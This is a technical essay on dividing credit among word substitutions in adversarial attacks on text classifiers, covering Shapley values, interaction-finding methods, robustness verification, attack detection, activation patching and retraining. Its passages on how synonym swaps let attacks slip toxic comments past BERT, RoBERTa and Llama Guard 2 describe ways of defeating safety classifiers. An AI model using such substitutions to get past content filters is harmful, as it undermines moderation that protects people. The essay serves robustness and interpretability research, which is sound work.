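When an attack changes several words, anyone who wants to repair the model needs a rule for dividing the credit among the changes to decide which one to look at first. If the changes interact, sensible rules can rank the same words in opposite orders.

### One attack under different rules

Suppose an attack on a review makes three substitutions, a, b and c. The review starts with a margin of 2.0, measured in raw scores before the softmax, so the label flips when the fall in margin, v, is more than 2.0. (The numbers are invented.)

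| Substitutions made | Fall in margin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | right |
| b | 0.5 | right |
| c | 1.5 | right |
| a and b | 2.4 | wrong |
| a and c | 1.8 | right |
| b and c | 1.8 | right |
| a, b and c | 2.6 | wrong |

Change c alone does three times as much damage as a or b alone, so a greedy search would take c first. Adding a brings the fall to only 1.8, so the search also adds b and ends with all three changes. If we assign credit in this order, a contributed 0.3 and b contributed 0.8, although the two behave identically in the table.

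Undoing one change at a time from the finished attack reverses the ranking. Restoring the original word at either a or b recovers 0.8 of the margin and corrects the label, while restoring the word at c recovers only 0.2 and leaves the label wrong. The only minimal flipping set is {a, b}, so the label flips even without the change at c, which had looked strongest.

### Averaging over all orders

The Shapley value avoids picking one order by averaging over all of them:

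| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| a, c, b | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| b, a, c | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| b, c, a | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| c, a, b | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| c, b, a | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

For n changes, an equivalent formula, which *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) gives for the words of a text, adds up a change's effect over every set S of the other changes:

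φ(i) = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) applied Shapley values to attacks on images. They preferred Shapley values because no other rule for dividing credit has all four of the following properties. The values add up to the whole effect, which is 2.6 in our example. Changes that always contribute equally, like a and b, get equal credit. A change that adds the same amount whatever else has changed gets that amount as its credit. If two measures of the attack's effect are added together, each change's credit is the sum of its credits under the two measures.

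This is a good case for using the Shapley value to share out the fall in margin. But the label depends on whether the fall passes 2.0, and the calculation ignores that threshold, so c still comes first, with a value of 1.0.

The same averaging can divide credit for the flip itself, if v is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. In every order, the label flips when the second of a and b is added. Each of them comes after the other in half of the orders, so a and b each get 0.5 and c gets 0.

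| Rule | a | b | c | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the change alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Damage to the original text |
| Undo the change | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Margin regained by restoring one word |
| Shapley value of the margin | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Share of the total fall |
| Shapley value of the flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | How often the change tips the label |
| Minimal flipping set | in | in | out | Whether this flip needs the change |

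The choice matters for repairs. Suppose developers could retrain the model to remove one word's effect without changing the others. If they removed the effect of c, a and b would still flip the label together. If they removed the effect of a instead, b and c would lower the margin by only 1.8 and the attack would fail. Developers who followed the first or third row of the table would start with the wrong word.

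### Necessary and sufficient changes

A set of changes is sufficient if it flips the label without the other changes. A change is necessary to the finished attack if undoing it restores the right label. In the example, a and b are each necessary and are sufficient together, while c is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Undoing one change is the same as the "but for" test in law, under which a defendant's act caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test has a well-known flaw: it fails when either of two causes would have been enough alone. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, the house would have burned without the first fire, and also without the second, so by this test neither fire caused the damage.

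Attacks can have the same problem. Suppose the three substitutions have the same effects in a review whose margin starts at 1.4. Then c alone flips the label, and so do a and b together. If all three are in place, undoing any one leaves the label wrong, so the test finds no cause. A greedy search would have stopped after c, but an attack that starts by replacing many words at random could easily contain all three.

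Legal theorists repair the test by asking whether an act was a necessary part of some sufficient set of conditions. For an attack, that means checking whether the change belongs to any minimal flipping set. The answer depends on the starting margin, even when every substitution has the same effect:

| Starting margin | Minimal flipping sets | Flip credit for a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | {a, b} | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
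| 1.7 | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1.4 | {c}, {a, b} | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |

The credit for c rises from zero to two thirds, although the model handles the word in the same way. Credit for a flip therefore depends partly on how confident the model was in that text. The Shapley values of the margin stay at 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0 throughout, so they are better for comparing a substitution's effect across texts but worse for explaining why one label flipped.

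### Masked words and undone substitutions

All of these rules compare texts that contain different subsets of the substitutions. Most tools for measuring word importance, including TextFooler, instead delete words or mask them (replace them with a placeholder).

Deleting a word shows how much a model relies on it, but not how a particular substitute would change the score. In the earlier restaurant review, deleting "great" lowered the score for "positive" by 0.25, while replacing it with "terrific" lowered the score by 0.01 and replacing it with "whopping" lowered it by 0.34.

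Masking also produces texts unlike any the model saw in training. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give the example of "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier rated 99% positive. Masking its three most important words, "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", lowered the rating to 72%, but masking everything except "words" raised it to 95%. The classifier seems to have a default answer for nearly empty sentences, and this default affects the importance of every word.

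The default can differ between models that are equally good at their task. Crothers and colleagues masked words in Wikipedia comments, in order of importance, until the prediction changed. The RoBERTa classifier's prediction never changed for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT, although the two models had almost the same F1 score (0.907 and 0.903). RoBERTa's behaviour is arguably better, because about 91% of the comments were inoffensive and removing words from an inoffensive comment shouldn't make it toxic. But the gap is weak evidence of which words each model relies on in whole comments.

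They also found that texts become less like the training data as more words are removed. Masking one or two words in a long comment made little difference. The problem is therefore probably mild for TextFooler, which deletes one word at a time, and more serious for methods that mask many words at once.

In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) tested whether the words a model relies on are also the easiest to exploit. They ranked words in several ways, then measured how far BERT's score fell when they removed the top-ranked words. In a second test, they kept every word and looked for the smallest disturbance to the top words' vectors that would change the prediction.

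On SST-2, removing the words picked out by blanking one word at a time did more harm than removing those with the largest gradients (0.498 against 0.371). But fooling the model took a smaller disturbance to the vectors of the words with the largest gradients (0.546 against 0.655). The same pattern appeared on Yelp, while on news articles the gradients did better in both tests. The disturbed vectors need not match any real word, so this isn't a direct test of substitutions, but it suggests that ranking words by deletion can put the weak ones in the wrong order.

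Undoing a substitution by putting the original word back requires no placeholder, so every text compared is a mixture of real words from the original and the attacked text. Some mixtures are still odd. If an attack changes "the film was" to "the films were", undoing only one of the changes creates a grammatical error that neither full version contains. The credit also belongs to a pair of words, such as "film" and "films", rather than to either word alone.

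### Credit for actual substitutions

Computing exact Shapley values for an attack with n changes requires running the model on 2^n versions of the text. Twenty changes require about a million versions, so the values for longer attacks have to be estimated.

Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, estimated the credit for real word substitutions against BERT and RoBERTa. Their program, CLOSS, has a language model propose 30 substitutes for each important position. It then makes random sets of substitutions, all of the same size, and computes for each substitution s

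credit(s) = average v of the sets with s − average v of the sets without s

Each call to the classifier improves the estimate for every substitution in the set. With the default settings, this step takes about 300 calls, however long the text is.

Fixing the size of the sets changes what the credit means. With sets of two, a and b from the invented attack each score 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3, while c scores 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6. The negative score means that an attacker who can make only two changes shouldn't use one on c, not that c protects the correct label.

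CLOSS uses these scores to guide a beam search. On short IMDB reviews, it failed to change BERT's label 4.1% of the time. When Pope and Fern replaced the scores with a gradient ranking, the failure rate rose to 11.6% and the share of words changed rose from 2.8% to 5.1%. Widening the beam did not eliminate the difference.

This is good evidence that measuring substitutions in combination helps a search, but part of the gain may come simply from trying the actual substitutes. The gradient ranking scores positions, so all 30 substitutes at a position get the same score.

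Pope and Fern also noticed pairs of changes that seemed to work only together, but they don't report how common these were. CLOSS can change a text's true label, so many of its edits are not attacks. It still comes closest to dividing credit among the words of an attacked text.

Wang and colleagues, from the same research group as the earlier work on interaction and transfer, used two different rules in their image study. For the first, they divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid and ran new attacks that could alter only some of the squares. A square gets credit if being allowed to alter it lets the attack succeed with smaller changes. This measures how much protecting that part of the image would hinder an attacker, and it doesn't depend on the changes one search happened to make.

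One study compared two kinds of attack on images, one that limits the total size of the changes and one that limits the largest change to any pixel. The maps of credit for the two attacks overlapped by 0.68 to 0.76, where 1 means identical maps, while the maps of the changes overlapped by only 0.47 to 0.67. Each figure comes from only ten images, but the results suggest that different attacks may exploit the same fragile regions even when their visible changes differ. A similar test for text would rerun the search several times, each time forbidding changes to a different word.

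The second rule divides the credit for one finished attack among its altered pixels by restoring different sets of them to their original values. To find groups that cooperate, Wang and colleagues treat a group as a single player, compute its Shapley value and subtract its members' separate values. This method can miss cooperation between two changes. In the text example, a and b have strong synergy, but treating them as one change gives a Shapley value of 1.75, only 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. The formula gives the same 0.15 for a and c, which are slightly redundant.

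Work on images made the calculation practical by splitting each pixel's change into many tiny steps and using gradients to estimate each step's effect. That shortcut doesn't carry over neatly to text, because there is no word halfway between "film" and "films".

### Finding the interactions in a long text

Newer methods look for the combinations of words that matter before assigning credit. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word one score rate "never" and "fails" as positive individually, whereas their program, *SPEX*, finds that the two words are positive as a pair.

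SPEX masks different sets of words and records the model's output f each time. Any such output is a sum of terms, one for each possible set T of words:

f(masked words) = sum over T of F(T) × (+1 or −1)

The sign is negative if the mask covers an odd number of the words in T. A text of 100 words has 2^100 terms, so no program can compute them all. SPEX relies on sparsity, meaning nearly all terms are close to zero.

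SPEX chooses the masks so that the terms fall into a few hundred groups and each measurement gives the total of one group. Because large terms are rare, many groups contain only one large term. SPEX then repeats the measurements with shifted masks. Each shift either reverses the sign of the large term or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words the term contains. The pattern of signs identifies those words, and SPEX decodes it with an error-correcting method from digital communications that tolerates some wrong signs. It subtracts each term it finds from the other totals, which can expose more terms, and repeats the process.

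Kang and colleagues judge the result by its faithfulness, the share of the variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts for new random masks. They tested DistilBERT on movie reviews:

| Words in the review | SPEX | Best single-word method | Model calls by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | about 21,500 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 28,000–31,000 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 35,000–39,000 |
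| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | about 43,000 |

For reviews of 64 to 127 words, SPEX needed only 118 terms on average. Most of the improvement over single-word scores probably comes from pairs. A method that lists every pair scored 0.90 on reviews of 32 to 63 words, compared with 0.93 for SPEX, but was too slow for longer texts.

Estimated Shapley values had a faithfulness of −1.17 in this test on reviews of 64 to 127 words, which is worse than always predicting the average. Kang and colleagues don't find this surprising, because Shapley values have to add up to the output for the full text but need not predict the output for masked texts.

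Even a faithful list of single-word scores can miss what flips a label. When the method is applied to substitutions instead of masks, the best such list for the invented attack gives a and b about 0.88 each and c about 1.08, with a faithfulness of 0.85. But it predicts that a and b together lower the margin by only 1.7, when they lower it by 2.4, so it misses the only pair that flips the label.

The random masks that SPEX uses hide about half of the words on average, and Crothers and colleagues found that texts like these are far from the training data. A faithfulness of 0.87 means that SPEX predicts DistilBERT's behaviour well on half-masked reviews, but DistilBERT could behave differently on complete reviews with a few words replaced by synonyms.

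One case study comes closer to a real failure. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it is true that "You should not pull the lever". The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful combination of both uses with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle. This is nearly the reverse of a synonym attack, because the edit changed the right answer and the model failed to react.

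On the same puzzle, SPEX found that many words in a final remark about not having stretched pushed Llama 3.2 3B towards the wrong answer. Deleting the remark raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. Such an edit is a useful check on the explanation, but the model still answered wrongly most of the time.

### Fewer model calls

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed for the same faithfulness by about a factor of ten. They noticed that when a set of words interacts strongly, smaller sets within it usually do too, such as the pairs within a set of three. For the strongest interactions in reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one member were also among the strongest.

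ProxySPEX masks random sets of words and trains small decision trees to predict the model's output, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A branch of a tree can test for one word and then another, so it can represent a combination. ProxySPEX then calculates the interactions from the trees, without calling the model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough for reviews of 256 to 512 words.

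Butler and colleagues set the number of calls at 2 to 8 times n log₂ n, where n is the number of words. For 100 words, that is roughly 1,300 to 5,300 calls, while SPEX would need about 20,000. The saving in time was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT, because training the trees also takes time.

The trees do poorly when a combination of changes matters but the individual changes have no effect on average. For example, either of two changes can lower the margin while making both cancels the effect. Two changes that work only together are easier to find, because each has an effect in the half of the random sets that contain the other, so the trees can detect them separately. Five changes that work only together are harder to find, because only one random set in 32 contains them all.

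Another weakness is that ProxySPEX reports the interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP to correct for this. ProxySHAP calculates the interactions in the trees exactly, estimates the interactions in the trees' errors from the same model calls, and adds the two. Across 54 datasets, it was more accurate than ProxySPEX.

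The correction works best with few words, because its own error grows with the number of words and the size of the interactions, and it can make the estimates worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 words or other inputs. That would suit attacks, where only the changed words count, however long the text is.

### Using these methods on attacks

Kang et al. and Butler et al. tested their methods on ordinary texts and images, not on texts that an attack had altered. To apply the methods to an attack, one would switch each changed word between the original and its substitute instead of masking it. The mathematics would stay the same, and the text would no longer contain the unnatural placeholders that masking introduces.

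Sparsity might not carry over to the substitutions in an attack, however, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail without it. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) again reports that only a small fraction of the interactions in language models are large, but substitutions may differ. A search selects them because they work together on one text, so their interactions may be denser than those among the words of an ordinary review.

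Most attacks don't need the assumption. With up to 14 changed words, trying every combination takes at most 16,384 calls, fewer than the 21,504 that SPEX makes at the setting in the table. A typical attack on a single sentence changes two or three words, so four or eight versions of the text are enough to compute every rule exactly. Sparse methods become useful for attacks on long articles, which can change nearly a hundred words.

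## Tests that turn a successful attack into evidence of a weakness

Trying every mixture of original and substituted words shows what each change did in one text. It doesn't show whether the same change would fool the model elsewhere, or where inside the model the error arose. Of the four things that "vulnerable" can mean, a successful attack proves only that the text can be flipped. Each of the other claims needs its own experiment, with a comparison to rule out luck:

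| Claim | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The word is weak in this text | Run the model on every subset of the substitutions, then repeat the attack with other searches | Forbid changes to this word, then to a different word |
| The substitution is dangerous across texts | Make it in fresh texts | Random substitutions in the same texts |
| A component is at fault | Replace the component's output while the model reads the attacked text | The same replacement in random components |

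Intervening on components is routine in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what the parts of a model compute. Researchers also normally test triggers on fresh texts, but they rarely test single synonyms this way. The test for a word in its own text is less established because it applies credit-dividing methods to attacked texts, which few researchers have done. No published study appears to run all three tests on the same attacks.

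### The changed words in their own text

Testing every subset takes 8 model calls for an attack with three changed words and 1,024 for one with ten, but those calls cover only the substitutions that one search chose. In the invented review with the charming story, replacing "charming" with "quaint" flips the label alone, so if a search starts with that change, there are no other substitutions to compare. If we forbid changes to "charming", substituting in "brisk" and "sturdy" together still flips the label. If we also forbid changes to "lively", the remaining substitutions lower the margin by at most 0.35, and the attack fails. Forbidding changes to "story" makes no difference.

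"Charming" therefore makes this review easier to flip, because an attacker needs one change instead of two, but it isn't the only weak point. The evidence that a word is a weakness is strongest when different searches repeatedly change it and a thorough search that isn't allowed to change it finds no successful attack.

### The same substitution in fresh texts

The carry-over rate needs a baseline. Suppose replacing "film" with "films" flips 12 of 200 suitable reviews that the search never used. If other permitted replacements for "film" flip 10 of the same 200, "films" is not unusually harmful and the reviews are just easy to flip. If the other replacements flip only one, "films" probably has a harmful effect of its own. Both tests need to use the same reviews because a different group might happen to have smaller margins.

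A substitution that flips no predictions in 100 randomly chosen texts may still flip some in other texts. The true carry-over rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce no flips in 100 texts about 5% of the time. Recording how far the margin falls on each text gives more information than counting flips alone.

When researchers test many substitutions, some harmless ones can look dangerous by chance. If 50 harmless substitutions each have a 5% chance of looking dangerous, two or three will on average. Researchers can avoid being misled by choosing the most damaging substitutions on one half of the texts and measuring their effect on the other half.

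### Proofs that no small change can flip the label

A failed attack proves little, because a better search might have succeeded. Shi and colleagues' verification method replaces the search with a proof. It lets one word's vector move anywhere within a distance r of its starting point and calculates a lower bound on the margin over all those positions. If the bound is above zero, no vector within r can flip the label. The largest r that the method can prove safe is the word's certified radius.

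The calculation follows ranges of possible values through the network. For the products in self-attention, let x be an entry of a query and y an entry of a key. If x is at least l_x and y lies between l_y and u_y, then

l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

The lower limit on xy holds because (x − l_x)(y − l_y) can't be negative, and the upper limit holds because (x − l_x)(u_y − y) can't be either. Both limits are planes, which keeps the later steps manageable but adds error. For example, let x range from 1 to 3 and y from 2 to 4. At x = 2 and y = 3, the product is 6 and the limits are 5 and 7. At x = 3 and y = 4, the product is 12 but the lower limit is only 8.

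Such errors build up with depth. Shi and colleagues compared the certified radius with the distance to the nearest word that flips the label, which they found by trying every word in the vocabulary. The size of the smallest change that flips the label must lie between these two distances.

| Layers | Certified radius, Yelp | Nearest flipping word, Yelp | Radius as a share of that distance, Yelp | The same share, SST |
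|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% | 29% |

On Yelp, the nearest word that flips the prediction is about equally far away in all three models, so the certified radius probably shrinks more because the proofs get looser than because the models get weaker. A small certified radius therefore doesn't prove that a model is weak, although a large one is evidence of strength.

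The radii can still be used to rank words within a text. Shi and colleagues treated the words with the smallest radii, relative to the length of their vectors, as the most important. They checked the ranking on 100 SST sentences, using human ratings of each word from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). A word's sentiment strength is the distance between its rating and the neutral rating of 2.

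| Ranking method | Average strength of the most important word | Average strength of the least important word |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Gradients | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Distance to the nearest flipping word | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The certified radius was much better at identifying unimportant words, which on Yelp were mostly full stops and "the". But the test rewards a method for finding words that express sentiment. A small radius around such a word is no more a fault than a high attention weight on it. If the vector for "terrible" moves far enough, it may represent praise, and the label should then change.

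These results come from small models that Shi and colleagues trained from scratch. They considered BERT too difficult to verify tightly, and the word-ranking test used a model with a single layer. They averaged the distance comparison over only ten short texts per dataset. For changes to two words, they give certified radii but not the nearest pair of words that flips the prediction, because trying every pair would take too long. Each certificate covers only one text, so it can't support a claim about a word in general.

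### How far verification has come

Later methods have tightened the proofs. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) replaced the straight-line limits on the softmax with curved ones and proved that the curved limits are at least as tight as the straight ones everywhere.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, computed the exact smallest change that causes an error. They had to replace the softmax with sparsemax, a function made of straight segments, and use small models that predict when a car will leave its lane to do this. An exact method eventually either finds an error or proves that none exists, while an approximate one can fail to certify a text that is safe.

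*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the limits on products by adding a second plane that is exact where the first one is worst. In the example above, the second plane's lower limit at x = 3 and y = 4 is 12, which equals the product. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid limit, so the program adjusts the weights until it finds a proof or stops without one.

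They tested ten sentiment classifiers with up to six layers, including TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT, while varying one word's vector. For six-layer models, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues' method. Even so, Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

Researchers have certified larger models only against much smaller changes. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested BERT-tiny, a miniature BERT, on SST-2 sentences. For 95% of them, they certified that the predicted label would stay the same if every word's vector moved slightly. They also obtained some certificates for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. But the vectors could move only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so these certificates don't cover real substitutions. For whole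 models, the calculation also relies on a sampled estimate with a safety factor, so the guarantee is weaker than a complete proof.

### Finding the changed words by masking

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, detect attacked texts by measuring how unstable the model's vectors are when words are masked. GPS ranks the words of a text by importance, usually with gradients, and masks the top 20 one at a time. After each mask, it measures how far the average of the model's final vectors has turned. A small LSTM takes the importance scores and the sizes of these shifts, in word order, and classifies the text as attacked or not.

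Tuck and Verma tested GPS on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT, with three datasets and three attacks. With gradient ranking, detection accuracy averaged 88.5% across the 18 tests, although it was below 85% in five of the six tests with BERT-Attack. When GPS masked random words instead, the average was 77.5%.

Better rankings of the changed words went with better detection, at least for attacks that replace whole words. Tuck and Verma scored each ranking by how close to the top it placed the changed words, then correlated this score with detection accuracy:

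| Attack | What it changes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Whole words | 0.655 |
| TextFooler | Whole words | 0.517 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters within words | −0.103 |

The correlation for DeepWordBug is indistinguishable from zero. GPS still detected its misspellings with 89.5% to 96.8% accuracy, so detecting an attack doesn't always depend on ranking the changed words highly. The correlation also varied by dataset, from 0.90 on AG News to a statistically insignificant 0.26 on IMDB.

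When attacks on RoBERTa changed one to six words in a Yelp review, more than 80% of the changed words were among the top 20 ranked by gradient. This helps locate an attack, but it isn't independent evidence that those words are weak points. TextFooler and BERT-Attack already choose important words to change, so an importance ranking should find many of them again.

The instability seems to be largely a property of the whole text. Masking the words with the largest gradients moved the vectors 1.93 times as far in attacked texts as in unaltered ones, and masking random words moved them 1.88 times as far. Tuck and Verma also left out texts whose substitutions failed to fool the model, so it is hard to tell whether GPS detects a weakness or just strange wording.

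### Replacing the output of one component

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a part of a model contributes to an effect. An activation is the output of a component, such as an attention head, for a given text. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers save an activation from a run on a clean input, insert it into a run on a corrupted input, and measure how far this restores the original answer.

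For a word attack, the original text is the clean input and the attacked text is the corrupted one. The recovery is

(margin after patching − attacked margin) / (original margin − attacked margin)

The invented attack with a, b and c lowered the margin from 2.0 to −0.6, a drop of 2.6. If restoring one head's activation raises the margin to 0.7, the recovery is 1.3 / 2.6 = 0.5.

High recovery doesn't prove that a component is faulty. Restoring the input vectors of all the changed words always gives a recovery of 1, because it undoes the attack. A head with high recovery may also be working normally on a bad vector from an earlier layer.

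Two comparisons make the test stricter. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a study of how language models apply rules from examples in a prompt, uses both. The first patches the same number of heads picked at random. The second patches the original heads with activations from a prompt that has the same rule but different words. In a word attack, the second comparison could use activations from another review with the same correct label. If they restore the margin just as well, the head may carry a general signal for that label and nothing specific to the substituted word.

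García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for faulty components in GPT-2 Small as it completed three-letter acronyms, for example by adding "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". They replaced each attention head's activation with one from a prompt with a different third word. Three heads mattered most, and further tests suggested that they copy the capital letter of the third word.

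They then used gradients to find third words that made GPT-2 Small fail. Words beginning with A or S were heavily over-represented. In the failures for both letters, head 10.10, one of the three heads, lowered the correct answer's score the most and pushed the model towards "Q".

That last step is weaker evidence than the first, because García-Carrasco and colleagues measured how much each head directly added to the scores but did not replace head 10.10's activation in the failed prompts to see whether that restored the correct letter. The attack differs from a synonym attack because a new third word can change the correct answer.

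*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) used patching to trace how a text classifier relied on certain names as shortcuts to a label. The feed-forward network in the first layer picked up information about the name, and a few later attention heads passed it on to the prediction. One of those heads attended more to the shortcut names than to random names. This is a plausible mechanism for the kind of fault that carries over, where the model treats a word as a sign of a label.

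### Switching off heads in attacked classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, came closest to testing the components behind word-substitution attacks. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that detect toxic comments. In one comment, replacing "observations" with "terms" made a classifier miss the insult in "consistent with those of most imbeciles". They then set each attention head's output to zero in turn and counted how many attacked texts the classifier labeled correctly.

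| Model | Dataset | Accuracy regained by switching off one head |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Jigsaw (comments written by people) | 50.5 points |
| RoBERTa | Jigsaw | 70.4 points |
| BERT | ToxiGen (statements written by GPT-3) | 23.6 points |
| RoBERTa | ToxiGen | 23.5 points |

Accuracy on the attacked texts had been close to zero. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga chose the heads using half of the attacked texts and tested them on the other half, the results changed by less than one point. So the effect of these heads carries over to other attacked texts.

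The Jigsaw results can be explained without a faulty head, because switching one off may simply have made RoBERTa answer "non-toxic" more often. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments targeted were toxic. The attack on RoBERTa succeeded on 2,415 comments, so at least 76% of those were non-toxic comments that the attack made the model call toxic. A classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would therefore score at least 76% on them, more than the 70.6% that RoBERTa reached with one head switched off.

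Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that the Jigsaw heads mainly detect toxicity. When they raised the share of toxic comments in a test set of unaltered comments from 10% to 90%, the accuracy lost by switching off RoBERTa's two most vulnerable heads rose from 1.7 to 36.9 points. Switching off these heads shows that they affect the prediction, but part of the improvement comes from making the classifier less likely to label any comment toxic.

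Setting an activation to zero can also put the model into a state that no real text produces, so García-Carrasco and colleagues used activations from other prompts instead.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga extended the experiment to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. Switching off one of its 1,024 heads regained 37.3 points on attacked ToxiGen texts, but they did not measure how much this reduced accuracy on unaltered texts. None of the ten heads that mattered most for attacked texts were among the ten that mattered most for unaltered ones, which might mean that the attack exploits a separate route through the model.

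A component that matters in one text may have little effect in another. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes a classifier that reads BERT's activations to detect machine-written text. Replacing 62 of 9,216 activations in a human-written news article with those from a machine-written one raised the estimated probability of machine authorship from 0.7% to 65.4%. But the same kind of replacement changed the classification of only 47 of 750 texts (6.3%).

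Even a head's apparent role can be fragile. Zhang and colleagues examined two heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had described as detecting repeated words. For one head, they could prove in all 60 prompts they tried that very small changes to the word vectors would not change its strongest attention target, but they could prove this for the other head in only one prompt.

### Retraining on the successful attacks

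Retraining can test whether a set of substitutions reveals a shared weakness. If a model trained on some attacked texts also resists the same substitutions in new texts, the attacks had something in common that the model could learn. Models retrained on texts altered by Ribeiro and colleagues' replacement rules resisted the same replacements in new texts.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga retrained their classifiers on a mixture of three unaltered texts to every attacked one. They compared this with switching off the two most vulnerable heads:

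| Model and dataset | Attacked texts correct, two heads off | Attacked texts correct, retrained | Accuracy on ordinary texts, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0% | 65.8% | 94.9% → 88.7% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1% | 59.1% | 94.5% → 83.6% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1% | 45.3% | 82.3% → 82.9% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8% | 58.9% | 86.2% → 86.5% |

Retraining on the attacks improved the ToxiGen classifiers without lowering their accuracy on ordinary texts, but they still mislabelled 41% to 55% of the attacked texts. On Jigsaw, retraining left both classifiers less accurate on ordinary comments than a classifier that always answers "non-toxic", which would score about 92%. Better results on attacked texts therefore don't always mean that retraining has repaired a fault.

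Training that disturbs the word vectors gave unstable results on Jigsaw. BERT classified 42.7% of the attacked texts correctly after three passes through the data, but only 10.9% after a fourth. So a single good result after retraining is little evidence that the weakness is gone.

A stricter test would attack the retrained model again. If the old substitutions stop working in new texts but a new search succeeds just as often with other words, the model was weak to the old substitutions but had other weaknesses too. If the new search also succeeds less often, the old and new attacks probably shared a cause. For example, BERT became more resistant to ordinary attacks after Xu and colleagues retrained it on one-word changes, while HackAttend still succeeded against models that had become much more resistant to TextFooler.

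The comparison should include a model trained on the same number of random synonym substitutions. Extra training can change margins throughout a dataset, and practice with unusual wording may help regardless of which words the attack changed. The results would suggest that the attack found especially informative words only if training on its substitutions helped more than training on the random ones.
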